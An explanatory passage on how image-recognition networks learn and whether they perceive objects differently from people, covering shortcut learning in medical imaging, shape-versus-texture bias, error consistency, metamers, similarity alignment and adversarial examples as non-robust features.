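# Whether deep learning models perceive objects differently from humans, and what this means for medical patterns found by machines

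## How image networks learn, and the question their medical findings raise

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program called a neural network learns from many examples how to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an answer, such as the name of the object in it. Hospitals hold millions of X-rays, scans and eye photographs with diagnoses attached, and researchers have trained networks on them for about a decade. Many of these networks detect fractures or tumours, as radiologists do, but others predict things that no doctor reads from the image.

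Type 2 diabetes, which doctors diagnose with a blood test, is an example. In *Opportunistic detection of type 2 diabetes using deep learning*, Pyrros, Borstelmann and colleagues (2023) trained a network to detect it from ordinary chest X-rays. The network did well enough that they propose using it to screen people who had an X-ray for some other reason. They made heat maps of the parts of the image that most affected the network's answer. These marked the centre of the chest, the lower neck, the armpits and the upper abdomen, where radiologists do not routinely report anything that bears on diabetes. Pyrros and colleagues think the network responds to fat stored deep in the trunk, a known risk factor, and to how dense the ribs and collarbones appear. That is plausible, but the marked regions are compatible with several other explanations.

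Networks can also tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which ophthalmologists cannot do better than chance, as *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* notes. Penn Medicine's *AI model can uncover unseen health issues in CT scans* (2026) announced Percival, a model that finds patterns human eyes might have missed. Whether such patterns are discoveries about the body depends a good deal on how a network comes to use them.

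### From an image to a prediction

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Pyrros and colleagues shrank every X-ray to 384 by 384 pixels and recorded brightness in whole numbers from 0 to 255, so each X-ray became 147,456 numbers.

Their network was convolutional, the usual type for images. Its first layer holds many small grids of numbers, called weights, and slides each grid across the image. At every position it multiplies each pixel by the weight over it and adds up the results. A three-by-three grid with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right gives zero on an even patch of grey and a large number where the image changes from dark to bright, left to right, so it detects vertical edges. The next layer does the same to the output of the first, and so on through a few dozen layers, which lets later layers respond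 to larger and more complicated patterns. The last layer produces a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability of diabetes.

Nobody chooses the weights. They start as random numbers, and the first predictions are worthless. Training improves them by means of labelled examples: X-rays for which the right answer, or something that stands in for it, is already on record. For each one the computer compares the network's output $p$ with the label $y$, which is 1 for a patient with the disease and 0 for a patient without it, and calculates a penalty, the loss:

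$$L = -[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,]$$

If the patient has diabetes and the network gives 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. If it gives 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. The computer then uses calculus to work out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Pyrros and colleagues went through their 218,758 training images 23 times in batches of 128, adjusting the weights roughly 39,000 times over three days.

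Pyrros and colleagues took the training labels from billing codes, with a 1 if the patient's record contained a code for the disease and a 0 if it did not. Strictly speaking, the network therefore learned to predict the code rather than the disease, and a patient with undiagnosed diabetes counted as healthy.

### Measuring how well a network predicts

A network with millions of weights can memorise its training images, so researchers hold some images back. They usually divide the images into three parts: training data, which the computer uses to adjust the weights; tuning data, which the researchers use to choose settings such as the size of each adjustment; and test data, which nobody uses until the end. All the images of one patient should go into the same part, because otherwise the network may just recognise patients from its training images.

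The most common score on test data is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the network scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Suppose two patients with diabetes get scores of 0.8 and 0.3, and three without it get 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a patient who has diabetes with one who does not, and the network ranks all but one pair correctly (0.3 against 0.5), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The diabetes network reached 0.84 on 9,943 patients who had no images in the training data.

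The AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, recommend reporting it, but they point out that dividing every probability a model gives by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, even though patients at extreme risk would then appear safe. There is also no AUC above which a model counts as useful, and the AUC doesn't show how the network arrived at its ranking.

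### Why training rewards any pattern that predicts

The loss formula contains only the prediction and the label, with no term for anatomy, disease or medical sense. If a property of the image helps separate patients labelled 1 from those labelled 0, adjustments that make the network depend on it will lower the loss, whatever the property is. A property that a person or network uses to reach a judgement is called a feature. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe this sort of training as picking "any feature" that is sufficient to tell the classes apart in the data at hand.

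Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy problem. They trained a simple network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned the positions. At least three rules fitted the original pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels (the moons were smaller). Testing on pictures with the same layout cannot reveal which rule the network learned, and nothing in the training data indicates that the experimenters intended shape. The network's design also affects which rules it can learn. A convolutional network could not have learned the position rule here, though it could learn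 many other unintended rules.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) give a medical example in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*. They trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH X-rays, so Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the images with pneumonia but only 20% of those without. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without looking at the X-rays, would therefore predict pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861.

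A network can do that ranking because the image contains traces of the hospital it came from. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images. One strong clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left and right. But the researchers also divided each image into 49 regions and found that, on average, 36 of them were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty, so removing the token would not have helped much.

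Networks can recognise which hospital an image came from, but that does not prove that the pneumonia network used this information, so Zech and colleagues tested whether it did. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with the same overall rate of pneumonia, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients from a third source, in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the first score rose to 0.899 and the second fell to 0.641. The network appeared to improve but had become worse at detecting pneumonia. The hospital here is a confounder, a factor associated with both the image and the outcome. The rule that exploits it is a shortcut, which works until the association breaks.

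### What outside data can settle

The Indiana patients provided external validation, a test on people from hospitals or populations that played no part in building the model. Performance often falls in such tests. Ridley's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* reports on a review by Johns Hopkins researchers in which more than 80% of 86 algorithms did worse on external data, and 24% did substantially worse. A fall alone does not prove that a network used a shortcut. Zech and colleagues note that differences in how hospitals label their images or how ill their patients are can also raise or lower the score.

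The diabetes network has now been tested on patients from elsewhere twice. It scored 0.77 on 5,026 X-rays from Emory, a hospital in another part of the country. *Prediction of Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus From Chest X-Rays* (Lagari, Farooq and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test on 39,908 patients at a medical centre in Chicago, where the network scored 0.792. Of the Chicago patients, 53% were Black, whereas three-quarters of the original suburban patients were white. Independent investigators would have been preferable, since three of the five researchers had worked on the original network. Still, if the network had relied on a quirk of the suburban clinics' machines, it probably would not have scored this well elsewhere.

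It remains unclear what the network detects in the X-ray. Lagari and colleagues also predicted diabetes without any image, using age, sex, race, body mass index and the deprivation of the patient's neighbourhood, and got 0.766. Adding the network's score raised this to 0.808, so the X-ray contains information about diabetes beyond those facts. But a fair part of the network's performance on its own could come from estimating the patient's age and build, since Pyrros and colleagues had trained it to estimate age and body mass index at the same time as disease.

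Testing on external data can also miss some misleading patterns because they exist everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and the tube is much easier to detect on an X-ray than the collapse. A network that had learned to find tubes could pass its test at every hospital that treats the condition this way, but miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

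### Fine detail, blurring and heat maps

Some of the patterns a network can exploit are obvious once somebody points them out, like the tube or the metal token, but Geirhos and colleagues also mention high-frequency patterns that are almost invisible to the human eye. Frequency here means spatial frequency, or how often brightness rises and falls over a given distance. On an X-ray, the outline of the heart is mostly low-frequency, while the fine grain of bone and the speckle that the detector adds are high-frequency.

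Blurring, which engineers call low-pass filtering, removes an image's high frequencies and leaves the low ones. If a row of pixels has brightness 100, 110, 100, 110, replacing each neighbouring pair with its average makes every value 105 and erases the pattern. The same averaging turns 100, 100, 100, 200, 200, 200 into 100, 100, 150, 200, 200, which keeps the edge but softens it slightly. Researchers can therefore blur an image by degrees and see when a network's performance drops. This shows how fine the useful detail was, but not where it came from, since bone and detector both produce fine grain.

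Networks readily learn patterns of this kind. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes an experiment that added artificial patterns to chest X-rays that coincided perfectly with a disease label. When the pattern was noise spread over the image, the network became overconfident in its earliest layers. Small local marks had a large effect only in later layers, probably because a network needs more processing to detect them. Sharper vision alone does not explain what networks find, since Zech and colleagues shrank their X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels, which discards much of the detail a radiologist sees on screen.

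The heat maps in these studies are saliency maps, which score how much each part of an image affected the network's output. Pyrros and colleagues measured this by covering one small square of the image at a time. The part with high scores is the salient region. A saliency map shows where that region is, but *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (Salahuddin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2021) notes that it gives no information on how the region contributes to the prediction.

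### Three separate questions

The philosopher Cameron Buckner drew attention to what is at stake. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, considers features that help networks to predict and that humans find inscrutable, and asks which of them are real but open only to "alien" perception, and which are artefacts, patterns that come from the process and not from the thing studied. A lens flare in a photograph is an artefact in this sense, and it can still be useful for prediction. For medical images the issue divides into three questions:

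1. Does the network use something in the image that people do not use?
2. Is that thing a property of the patient's body?
3. How could anyone check?

To "perceive" here means to take information from an image and use it to reach a judgement. Networks and people both do this, and we can compare the information they take without assuming that a network has any experience of seeing.

A network can use a feature that people do not without that feature revealing anything about the patient. Suppose, as an invented example, that a network predicts brittle bones from X-rays of the hand, and the saliency map marks a patch beside the wrist that radiologists ignore when they judge bone strength. The hospital has two X-ray machines, and the older one, which stands next to the ward for elderly patients, leaves a faint grain in that part of the picture. The network might depend on this grain, which comes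 from the machine. It might instead depend on the fine structure of the patient's bone there, which people do not use and which may be worth knowing about. Or the patch might include the edge of a bone whose thickness radiologists already measure, in which case the feature is real but not new. X-raying the same hands on both machines would expose the grain. If the hospital has scrapped the old machine and never imaged anyone on both, that comparison is no longer possible, but the network's AUC on the stored X-rays is unchanged.

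## Ways in which a network can see an object differently from a person

When a network and a radiologist give different answers to the same X-ray, it is natural to say that the network sees the X-ray differently. That can mean at least four things, and each has its own test:

- The two may have different access to the image, because one gets finer resolution, more contrast or a longer look. If that is the whole difference, it should disappear when both get the same degraded input.
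- They may use different features, so that one relies on a property the other ignores. Changing that property and nothing else should then change only one set of answers.
- They may put different weights on features they share. An image in which two familiar properties point to different answers shows which one prevails.
- They may organise similarity differently, and disagree about which objects are alike even while naming all of them correctly. The test is to show three objects and ask which is the odd one out.

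Most of the evidence comes from photographs of everyday objects, where nobody doubts the right answer and anyone can take part.

### Texture against shape

In the best-known experiment, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested how much weight people and networks give to shape and texture. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, they made pictures in which the two indicated different objects, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the local patterns of another, to combine 160 photographs of objects with 48 of textures into 1,280 pictures. People saw each picture for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 categories. The instructions asked what object they saw and mentioned neither shape nor texture. Four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs,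 classified the same pictures. All four had correctly classified every object and texture image used to make them.

Of people's answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape. This share, called shape bias, was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks. ResNet-50 labelled the cat with elephant skin an Indian elephant.

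The networks could also use shape. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) reports that sixteen networks of this kind identified plain black silhouettes 54% of the time on average, compared with 75% for people and about 6% for guessing. The convolutional design did not force networks to prefer texture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. When they trained ResNet-50 on these images, its shape bias rose to 81%. Ordinary ImageNet had not required shape. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain an outline, had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary photographs but only 10% of the repainted ones.

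The original gap is well known, but its size is uncertain. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in images from this test. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the participants agreed with one another at 0.73 about the shapes but only 0.29 about the textures. If people can't tell what a texture is meant to be, their preference for shape is not very informative. Shape bias is also a ratio, so it doesn't measure how well a network recognises either property. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

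The scoring also distorts the results, because it considers only the 16 test categories although the networks had learned 1,000. When all 1,000 labels were allowed, ImageNet-trained convolutional networks gave the shape's label for 4% of the pictures and the texture's for 21%, so most of their answers matched neither. Kim and colleagues then built a new set of images with cleaner shapes and textures, and networks of the same kind identified 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures. The networks still recognised texture more often than shape, but only about 1.4 times as often, compared with about five times as often on the original pictures. Some of that change may come from the choice of categories, since Kim and colleagues picked objects that are easy to recognise by either shape or texture.

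### Mistakes on the same images

Shape bias compares one pair of properties. A broader approach is to ask whether networks and people fail on the same images. Two observers who are both right 80% of the time may find the same pictures hard or entirely different ones, and accuracy alone can't tell these cases apart. The measure that Geirhos and colleagues proposed in *Beyond accuracy*, called error consistency, starts from the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong, $c_{obs}$. Some of that agreement is luck. For observers with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, the expected share is

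$$c_{exp} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

and error consistency is the agreement beyond luck, divided by the most there could be:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

Suppose two observers each make 20 mistakes on the same 100 images. By chance they would share about 4 of them, so the expected agreement $c_{exp}$ is 0.68. If they actually share 12, they are both right or both wrong on 84 images, and $\kappa$ is 0.5.

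On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, the average $\kappa$ between two people's mistakes was 0.331. Between a person's mistakes and ResNet-50's, it was 0.068, barely above chance. AlexNet, a much weaker network from 2012, matched people no worse, at 0.080. ResNet-50's mistakes were very similar to those of CORnet-S, a network whose designers modelled it on the primate visual system. The $\kappa$ between these two networks was 0.711.

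A low score is good evidence that two observers work differently in some way, but a high score is weaker evidence that they work the same way, because different procedures can have the same output. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list by different methods but always produce the same result. A low score also does not identify which of the four differences is responsible, since even a person who has forgotten their glasses will make unusual mistakes.

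### How much of the difference is access

The glasses turn out to matter. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, worked with a standard benchmark of distorted pictures that people had seen for 200 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of visual noise. The most human-like model on it had been Imagen, an image generator that other researchers had turned into a classifier. They had suggested that learning to generate images made it see more as people do. Wolff and colleagues noticed something duller, that Imagen shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels and so throws away fine detail. They took OpenCLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and blurred its input without retraining it. The scores were:

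| | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| ViT-22B (2023) | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Imagen (2022) | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, input shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, input blurred | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Blurring removed the whole difference in shape bias and more than half of the gap in error consistency. This is because the eye's optics and the first stages of visual processing discard fine detail, especially when the view is brief. The blur that worked best closely matches the measured sensitivity of human vision at 200 milliseconds, and using that sensitivity as the filter gave almost the same result, 0.365.

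Part of the gain may be arithmetic, since two observers can only reach the highest consistency if their accuracies are close, and blurring lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to exactly the human level. But Imagen's accuracy was already near that level and its consistency was only 0.31, so accuracy can't explain the whole gain. Much of what looked like a different way of recognising objects seems to have come from giving the network a better view.

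The remaining difference is harder to measure, partly because the figure for human consistency varies. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, put consistency between people at about 0.39. By that figure, the blurred model would be almost as consistent with people as they are with each other. Keeping the model design fixed, they also varied the training goal between learning to label images and learning which images are probable. A mixture did better than either extreme on all six comparisons with people.

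*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reached a less optimistic conclusion. It compared people with 31 models, from old convolutional networks to CLIP and BLIP, which learn from images and text together, but did not include the frontier systems of 2026. Its innovation was to sort the distorted pictures by how hard people found them. On moderately hard pictures, convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers, a newer design that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. On very hard pictures, the transformers' errors were more human-like. Models that learned from images and text made fairly human-like errors on both, but no model came close to matching people as well as two people matched each other. Xu and colleagues infer that people share more visual features with one another than with any model. That may be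 right, but they did not adjust the models' input for the limits of the eye, so some of the gap could again come from differences in the visual information available to models and people.

None of this applies directly to radiologists, who can spend minutes on an image, enlarge it and change its contrast. Blurring is still a useful test in radiology, and researchers have used it to compare how radiologists and networks read mammograms.

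### Looking for the features themselves

One can test whether a network uses different features from people by constructing images that it treats as identical and checking whether people do too. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) did this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. In the study of colour, metamers are physically different lights that look the same. To make a metamer for a network, the researchers fed it a photograph and recorded the numbers that one of its layers produced. They then started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until that layer produced nearly the same numbers. Everything the network computes after that layer is then nearly the same too, so it gives both images the same label.

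A metamer is an image generated to produce nearly the same response as a natural image at one layer of a network. If that layer kept the information people depend on, people should recognise the metamer too. They usually could when the match was at an early layer, but many metamers matched at a late layer looked like meaningless patterns, because the network had discarded differences that matter a great deal to human vision. Metamers became easier to recognise when training discouraged non-robust features, whose link to the label can be reversed by a very small change to the image. Other networks often failed to recognise the metamers too, so part of what each network ignores is specific to that network.

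While metamers show what a network discards, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) examined what six vision transformers keep. Two were trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, and four were foundation models, which are trained on much larger collections and serve many purposes. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, a second kind of network, to break each model's internal numbers into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a component, with heat maps showing where, and an artificial image made to activate it. They then clicked where they expected the component to respond in a new image. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people, including written descriptions of the components.

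A model trained on labelled photographs and matched in size to the foundation models scored 86, where chance is 50. The foundation models CLIP and DINOv3 scored about 80, and SigLIP and DINOv2 about 71. People felt most confident about DINOv2, even though they located its components worst.

Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may owe some of their ability to "superhuman" features that people cannot readily make sense of. Their data also support a simpler explanation, that a model's components may respond to ordinary content but be hard to point to because they respond over wide areas of the image. Such wide responses were the strongest predictor of a low score, and people still scored well above chance for every model.

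The study also found no significant correlation between how interpretable a model's features are and how well the model performs. But it compared only six models, too few to distinguish a substantial trade-off from none. The correlations between interpretability and both ImageNet accuracy and skill at outlining objects were all negative, from −0.48 to −0.77.

### Which objects belong together

A network and a person might both name every animal and vehicle correctly but disagree about whether a horse-drawn cart is more like a dog or a canoe. The main source of human judgments of similarity is THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. About 12,000 people made 4.7 million choices about which of these objects was the odd one out in a group.

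In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*, 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues used these choices to adjust existing models. Networks tend to miss broad groupings that people find obvious, such as animals against tools. The researchers fitted a teacher model to the human choices, used it to generate similarity judgements for a far larger set of images, and then adjusted several foundation models to reproduce those judgements. The adjusted models matched people's judgements of both broad and fine similarities more closely. They also improved at some other tasks, such as learning a category from a few examples.

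A network can come close to human similarity judgements without being trained on any. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, split the ImageNet photographs in half along each of the three main dimensions of variation in CLIP's internal numbers, which gave eight broad classes. They trained a fairly simple convolutional network from scratch to sort photographs into these classes. It matched human similarity judgements better than every established model they tested, including CLIP and DINOv3. Even with only 10,000 training images, it beat a network of the same design that had learned 1,000 categories from about a million images. Eight classes defined by hand (natural or artificial, large or small, indoor or outdoor) also beat the 1,000 categories, so the effect does not depend on information from CLIP. Classes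 based on raw pixel values did not work.

This result is striking, but it also shows that a network can score well by making only coarse distinctions. The network was trained to sort objects into just eight groups, whereas people tell thousands of things apart. Two observers who agree that a gorilla is unlike a stick of asparagus may still rely on different fine details when they look at a bone.

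How similar two objects seem to a person can depend on what else is in view. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser et al., 2026) used judgements that people had made with an extra picture present. In one example, the choice is between a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe. With a deer beside them, the dog and the cart belong together and the canoe is the odd one out. Without the deer, a model grouped the cart and the canoe together as vehicles. Letting the model's similarities change with the context raised its accuracy in predicting human choices by up to 15%.

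### Why a high alignment score does not show shared features

Many studies of similarity reweight and mix a network's internal numbers to fit human judgements as closely as possible before comparing the two. This is reasonable because a network might contain the right features in the wrong proportions. But a flexible enough fit can make a network seem to represent objects as people do even when it doesn't.

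Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured how serious this is. They took 20 vision models and fitted each to 4.5 million human choices from THINGS. The fit produces a similarity $S$ for every pair of images, and the chance that image $a$ is the odd one out depends on how alike the other two are:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T} + e^{S_{ac}/T} + e^{S_{bc}/T}}$$

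The number $T$ sets how random the choices are, and Avitan and Golan tuned it so that the models were as inconsistent as people.

The researchers then replaced the people with one of the models. They used it to generate artificial choices and fitted all 20 models, including that one, afresh to those choices. The model that generated the choices should have predicted them best. It did so more often as the amount of data grew, but its success rate levelled off below 80%, even with millions of choices. In the remaining cases, a model with different internal features predicted the choices better. The errors systematically favoured some models over others and came largely from the fitting, which had changed the models' similarity structure.

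The problem is worse in real studies because the human visual system is not among the candidates, so the best-fitting network is only the best of a set that we know to be wrong. Mehta and Bonner avoided this problem in their main comparisons by fitting nothing to the human data. But an unfitted match, like a high error consistency, can arise even when the network and the person rely on different properties. If one person arranges coins by weight and another by diameter, they may well put them in the same order.

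### What people and networks can do, and what they happen to do

All these comparisons rest on behaviour in a particular task, which can mislead. The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) makes this point in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, using a distinction from linguistics. Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is what it does on a given occasion. A fluent speaker who stumbles over a sentence when tired still knows the grammar. Firestone recommends putting machines under human limits, putting people under machine limits, and adapting the task to each so that it tests the same ability. The blurring experiment followed the first recommendation, and much of an apparent difference in competence disappeared.

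Networks confidently label some pictures that look like static or abstract patterns as familiar objects, such as a robin. These pictures are weaker evidence than they had seemed that machine vision is alien, because a network has to choose from its list of labels, whereas a person is free to call the picture nonsense. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) had people choose from labels too. When participants had to guess which of two labels a machine had given, they were right about three-quarters of the time, and they still beat chance when choosing among 48.

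Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) challenged this in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* They reanalysed the data and ran new experiments, and found that agreement between people and machines was much weaker and more variable, depended on which pictures and alternative labels the experimenters chose, and was absent for some kinds of picture. The task is also limited, because a person can guess that a machine would label a patch of orange "robin" without seeing a bird in it. At most, the result shows that people can detect some of the features behind these labels, though they ordinarily give them little weight.

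In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether pictures altered to fool networks also fool people. They calculated slight alterations that made a group of networks, each fitted with a filter that imitated the eye, mistake a cat for a dog, for example. No pixel changed by more than 32 on the scale from 0 to 255. People saw each picture for less than a tenth of a second and chose between two labels, and they made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals. The same alterations turned upside down did much less harm, so the mistakes came from the content of the alterations and not just from added clutter. The effect was modest, and a person given more time will usually recognise the cat. The results suggest that human vision responds to some of the same patterns early on, and then corrects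 the mistake.

Firestone's distinction between what a system does and what it can do is harder to apply to networks than to people. ResNet-50 came to prefer shape after training on repainted photographs, but that training replaced its weights. The experiment showed what the design can learn, and it is debatable whether that counts as something the original network could already do. The distinction also matters for medical images. Radiologists do not report diabetes from chest X-rays, but nobody trains them to, so this does not show that they can't. A fair test would show them pairs of X-rays at the network's resolution, one from a patient with diabetes and one from a patient without. They would choose which patient has diabetes and be told after each choice whether they were right. Their share of correct choices on new pairs would be directly comparable with the network's AUC of 0.84.

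## The argument that networks use predictive features people cannot see

Some researchers claim that networks use predictive patterns people cannot see at all, which goes further than saying that networks and people weigh properties differently. The main evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images with small changes calculated to make a network give a wrong answer. In one well-known case, described by Buckner, a network classified an altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, although people could not see the alteration.

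The calculation is much like training, except that the computer adjusts the pixels instead of the weights. It works out how each pixel affects the network's answer, then changes the pixels slightly to make the answer the attacker wants more likely. It repeats this many times, and pulls the image back whenever it differs too much from the original. The altered image often fools other networks too, including ones with a different design and different training images, which would be odd if the mistake were just a fault in one network.

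Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the alterations in adversarial examples change patterns that predict the label in ordinary photographs. Most researchers had previously treated adversarial examples as malfunctions.

### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a task with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number, scaled so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over all images. It is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho$ above zero, if it correlates with the label at least that strongly on average:

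$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

Now suppose an adversary may add any change $\delta$ from a set $\Delta$ of small changes, and picks the worst one for each image. The feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma$ above zero, if it still correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second even at $\gamma = 0$. It predicts the label in ordinary images, but small changes to the image can make it predict the wrong label.

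In an invented example, an X-ray has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 255, and half the patients have a disease. In those patients, the odd columns of pixels are one level brighter than they would otherwise be, and the even columns are one level darker. Healthy patients have the opposite pattern. Each pixel also varies at random by about 20 levels, which hides the stripes and makes any single pixel nearly useless. But subtracting the average of the even columns from the average of the odd ones almost cancels out the random variation. The result is about +2 with the disease and −2 without it, give or take 0.4, so its usefulness is $2/\sqrt{2^2+0.4^2}$, or 0.98. An adversary who can change every pixel by two levels can shift the result by 4, which turns +2 into −2 and lowers the usefulness to −0.98.

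The average brightness of the lungs, by contrast, might be 20 levels above the midpoint in patients with the disease and 20 below in the others, give or take 10. Brightness is less useful than the stripes, at 0.89, but the same adversary can shift it by only 2 levels, which lowers its usefulness to 0.80. Ordinary training somewhat favours the stripes. Adversarial training favours brightness because it calculates the loss on the worst altered version of each image, which penalises reliance on any feature that a small change can flip.

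Whether a feature counts as robust also depends on how large a change we allow. If the adversary could move each pixel by at most half a level, +2 would fall only to +1, and the stripes would be robust.

### Training on images stripped of fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues ran two experiments, mainly on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten categories such as cats, frogs and trucks. In the first, they made a robust network by adversarial training and used it to rebuild the training set. For each photograph, say of a frog, they took another photograph at random, instead of starting from noise, and altered it to make a metamer of the frog photograph at the robust network's last layer before the answer. They labelled the result "frog". Because the starting photograph was random, anything in it that the robust network did not respond to should have had no connection with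 the label.

They then trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way. As a control, they rebuilt the images with an ordinary network instead of a robust one. All the accuracies below are on the original test photographs, with and without adversarial changes:

| Training | No changes | Changes of size 0.25 | Changes of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
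| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

A change of size 0.5, spread evenly over the photograph, would alter each colour value by about 2.3 levels out of 255. The network in the third row withstood such changes far better than the one in the first, although only their training images differed. Fragility therefore depends on the training data, not just on the training method.

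Later tests suggest that the stripping was incomplete. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and let the adversary change each colour value by up to 8 levels. The new network's accuracy fell to 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. They found that the new network still used fragile features, probably because robust features are partly made of fragile ones.

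The drop from 95.3% to 90.8% under adversarial training may overstate the value of the fragile features that the network gave up. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) attributes part of this loss to the difficulty of learning certain features by adversarial training.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

The second experiment matters more for the claim about human sight. It had four steps:

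1. Train an ordinary network on the original photographs.
2. Choose a wrong label for each photograph, and alter the pixels very slightly so that the network gives that label.
3. Give the altered photograph the wrong label, so that to a person the whole training set looks mislabelled.
4. Train a new network on this set, and test it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

The researchers chose the new labels at random in one version, and in the other they moved every category along by one, so that every cat was labelled "deer", every deer "dog" and every dog "frog". They repeated both versions on larger photographs of nine groups of animals from ImageNet.

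| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, labels moved by one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The most informative result is that the new network gave the true label for 43.7% of the test photographs. It gave the moved label, such as "dog" for a deer, for only 16.2%. Every deer in the training set was labelled "dog", so a network that had learned what deer look like would call a real deer a dog and score close to zero. Only the slight alteration to the training images connected the label "deer" with real deer. When Ilyas and colleagues made the alterations with a robust network instead, the true label's share fell to 5.8% and the moved label's rose to 65.5%.

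These results support a short argument:

1. The patterns in the alterations predict the labels of new, ordinary photographs.
2. People do not use these patterns.
3. So networks use real regularities that people miss.

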